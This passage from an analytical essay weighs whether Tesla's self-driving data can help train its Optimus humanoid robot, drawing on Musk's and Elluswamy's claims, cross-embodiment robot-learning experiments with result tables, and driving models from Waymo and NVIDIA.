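The most striking example of generalisation in the 2026 talk still came from driving. Elluswamy said that Tesla's first driving software for China was trained without data from China, and he showed a car reversing along a narrow mountain road until an oncoming car could pass. Selected clips cannot show how often the software failed there.

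By October 2026 Tesla was planning on the assumption that its driving data would not be enough to train Optimus. Musk told investors that, to get the training data, the company needed to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise at an "Optimus Academy" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). Elluswamy said the robots would first learn by watching people and then practise by themselves. If 20,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would produce about 46 years of experience daily, roughly a tenth of what the cars generate. Driving data might still reduce how much practice Optimus needs, but Tesla hasn't said by how much.

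Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that on the same call Musk listed the AI, the hands and durability among the problems to solve before Tesla delivers Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027. The fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, and Tesla wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month. Early production has begun in Fremont, California. Lambert judged that XPeng and Boston Dynamics were at least as far along.

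In July, Tesla said that Optimus would be the first humanoid to learn to work without being programmed, according to PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching* (2026). In October, Musk promised that within a month or two he would release a video of the robot doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. In an interview reported on 19 November, he again promised a demonstration within two months, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (2026).

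In public, Optimus has done much simpler things. *Tesla Optimus makes its UK public debut at Battersea Power Station* (Modern Robotics, 2026) reports that the robot waved to visitors at a London ice-rink event on 5 and 6 December, where Tesla invited people to take selfies with it. Waving is a poor test of manipulation because it involves no contact with objects. Staged humanoid videos also deserve caution, because a person with a remote control is usually behind them or the movements are preprogrammed, according to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026).

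In early December Musk also presented "Groktimus", which plays computer games in real time. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) reports that it combines Tesla's driving and robot vision technology with the language model Grok. Games require fast perception and decisions, so success at one would be some evidence that those abilities carry over, but not evidence about controlling a robot's hands.

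### Training one policy on cars and arms

Yang and colleagues, from Stanford, Berkeley and Google DeepMind, came closest to the direct test. They trained one policy on recordings from robot arms, small mobile robots and cars. Each example paired camera images and an image of the goal with the movement that followed.

The researchers had noticed that a camera on a robot's wrist sees much the same change when the hand approaches a cup as a camera on a vehicle sees when the vehicle approaches a doorway. They therefore converted vehicle movements into arm movements, so that "forward" became "down toward the table" and "left" stayed "left". A vehicle has no wrist or gripper, so the researchers set those controls to zero. A driving example could therefore teach the arm something about approaching an object but nothing about gripping one.

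The arm then attempted five tasks, 20 times each, after training on different mixtures of data. GNM contains recordings from mobile robots in offices, on pavements and off road. M3ED contains recordings from cars, legged robots and drones. The driving data came from a large public collection of car recordings.

| Training data | Familiar objects in clutter | New objects in clutter | Picking from a shelf | Average of all five tasks |
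|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms only | 65% | 20% | 30% | 51% |
| Arms, driving and M3ED | 55% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Arms and GNM | 75% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Arms, GNM and driving | 80% | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| Arms, GNM, M3ED and driving | 80% | 55% | 60% | 72% |

Navigation and driving data together raised the arm's average success from 51% to 71%, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Most of the gain came from the mobile-robot data (GNM). Driving data and M3ED without GNM gave no improvement. Adding driving data to GNM raised the average from 64% to 71%, but with 100 attempts per mixture, a seven-point difference could easily be chance.

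Training on car recordings worked no better for small robots learning to navigate. A wheeled robot trained on data from robot arms, driving and M3ED reached its goal in 5% of runs in an office lobby and 30% in a kitchen. When trained on GNM alone, it reached its goal in 70% of runs in both places. This is evidence against the idea that driving data give robots a general ability to navigate, at least in the amounts used here.

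Yang and colleagues also examined what was transferring. In one task, GNM data raised the arm's success rate from 20% to 55% when the policy could see an image of the goal. Without the image, when grasping any object counted as success, the rate rose only from 40% to 45%. The arm therefore seems to have learned mainly to judge its position relative to a target. Recordings from offices and pavements also helped more than recordings from forest trails, perhaps because indoor scenes have sharper corners and objects with clearer edges. If that is the reason, recordings of motorway driving should help little with kitchen tasks.

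The network had 186 million parameters, and driving made up about 10% of its training data. A much larger network trained on Tesla's data might benefit more from driving. Still, this experiment was close to one that could have produced strong evidence for Musk's claim, and it produced very little.

#### From robots to cars

In *What Transfers in Navigation?*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in the other direction by training one network on ground robots indoors and outdoors, drones that follow written instructions, and driving. On NAVSIM's harder driving test, it scored 40.7 out of 100, compared with 35.2 for the same kind of network trained on driving alone. On the drone test, success rose from 42% to 55%.

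Part of the reason is that the driving network had only 53,100 driving samples to learn from, while the whole collection had about 8.6 million samples. A network with so few examples can gain a lot from any recordings of moving around obstacles, whereas Tesla's networks have plenty of examples. The driving network also never drove a whole route, either on NAVSIM or in the team's open-loop test on real driving recordings.

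Transfer can also do harm. The ground robots' data contained many examples of slowing to a stop at a goal. This helped drones, which had tended to fly away from their target after reaching it, and accounts for about four-fifths of their net gain. In driving, the combined network planned safer, more consistent paths, but they were also about 0.2 metres shorter over four seconds, possibly because the network had learned to stop.

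Ground robots' learned skills did not transfer well even between indoors and outdoors. A network trained only outdoors succeeded in 24% of indoor tasks, while one trained indoors succeeded in 94%. The same design worked in both places once it was trained on data from both. Similarly, Pomerleau used a separate network for each kind of road.

#### Between one hand and another

Transfer is much larger between machines that do similar work. In *One-Policy-Fits-All* (2026), researchers recorded two different robot hands working with different objects or in different parts of the workspace, then tested each hand on the objects or areas recorded only with the other. When trained only on their own recordings, the hands averaged 12.5% and 10.8% success over six tasks. Simply pooling the two sets of recordings raised those averages to 59.5% and 36.7%.

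*Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025) reported smaller gains. When a five-fingered hand and a simple gripper were trained together to pick up a block, the hand's success rate rose by 25 percentage points and the gripper's by 13. These results fit the pattern in the arm experiments, where data helped more when the scenes and movements were more alike. If that pattern holds, driving data is unlikely to help much in training robot hands.

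#### Sharing perception without sharing control

Driving and household work may have more in common in how a machine interprets a scene. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) is a single model trained on images and text from both fields. Its developers report leading results on 12 driving benchmarks and 17 robot benchmarks, and say that training in each field improves performance in the other.

The robot tests mostly ask the model to point to the right part of an object or answer questions about a plan. On one of them, the model scored 69.8, compared with 43.9 for the general model it started from. Its training included a stage on robot data, so the gain doesn't show how much training on driving added. Pointing correctly to a pan's handle also doesn't show that a model can lift the pan.

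*ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) similarly builds on a model that had learned to interpret scenes from driving, drones and robots but had no unified way to produce actions. This shared understanding gave its developers a starting point, but they still had to train the new version on specific action data to add navigation and manipulation.

### Robots in unfamiliar situations

General perception and control might still be near if robots are generalising well without any help from driving. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. According to a second *Media Monitor* digest (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that the most advanced robot systems, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail outside their training data. These systems are vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text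 and then learn from human demonstrations to output movements.

The hand experiments show that training data can limit a policy to a narrow range of conditions. One hand had learned the relevant skills from its own recordings, but it succeeded in 12.5% of attempts when tested in a new part of the workspace or with a new object. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the best mixture succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects in clutter and 55% with new ones. A household robot would face similar changes every day.

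There are signs that robot models can handle unfamiliar situations. Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not learned in training. Levine calls this compositional generalisation, meaning that the model combines familiar pieces in a new way. He gave earlier examples from laundry folding. When one of the company's robots picked up two T-shirts by accident, it put the second one back in the bin, although the researchers hadn't set out to teach it that. When Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out during a visit, the robot turned them the right way before folding them.

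The robot's developers did not choose Patel's test, but it was a single trial. Someone in the company might also have recorded a similar case and forgotten it, a possibility Levine acknowledges for a robot that stood a fallen shopping bag upright. To measure generalisation, outsiders would need to pick the homes, objects and instructions, run many attempts and count the failures, much as Teoh and colleagues did with crash reports.

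Researchers disagree about whether more data will close the gap. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea that it will fundamentally flawed, and LeCun said in January 2026 that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. That same month, NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang predicted that humanoids would match human-level ability within the year. The unsolved problems Musk listed in October make Huang's prediction look very unlikely.

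### General models at the wheel

General models might also help cars, since their training data covers much of the internet and includes descriptions of flooded roads, parades and escaped horses. Developers have tried to use that knowledge by having the general model either produce the driving plan or advise a faster network.

In 2024, Waymo's researchers adapted a general model, Google's Gemini, to driving. The resulting research model, EMMA, took camera images and written route instructions and produced the planned path, the positions of nearby objects and the layout of the road, all as text. Training it on the three tasks together improved its results on each. But it could process only a few images at a time, took no input from lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power.

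NVIDIA has released models of this kind for others to build on. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists its Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model for vehicles that has 10 billion parameters, and a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super. Both are meant to reason through a scene step by step as well as produce a path.

The simulator comparison by Gao and colleagues included one model of this type, AutoVLA, which combines a language model with driving actions. It beat the unmodified openpilot on NAVSIM but scored only about half as much as openpilot in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim. Neither had trained in AlpaSim, and one model can't represent the whole approach. But AutoVLA's training on language and images did not prevent the usual fall in performance when a policy's actions affect what happens next.

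By 2026 Waymo had chosen the second approach for its taxis, in which a vision-language model only advises faster networks. One reason is that such models are slow. Waymo also says they have too little spatial awareness to do the job alone, and faster chips wouldn't fix that. A model might understand that an officer is waving traffic to the left but misjudge the officer's position by a metre.

Tesla's Elluswamy said in 2025 that a single model can reason in words when a situation calls for it and otherwise produce the controls directly. An example in the 2026 talk showed the model inferring from a blocked road that it had to change its route. If this works reliably, Waymo's division into fast and slow models may be a temporary compromise. Elluswamy gave no figures for how often the reasoning is right or changes what the car does.

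Physical Intelligence's robots combine the two kinds of processing in one network. Levine says the company's π0 model adds a part for vision to Gemma, Google's open language model, and a separate part for producing movements, since these are continuous and have to come quickly. Such a robot gets its general knowledge from text and pictures that people put online, and its skill at moving from recordings of robots. Neither requires driving recordings, so a robot built this way could become very capable without settling whether work on self-driving cars had helped people learn how to build it.
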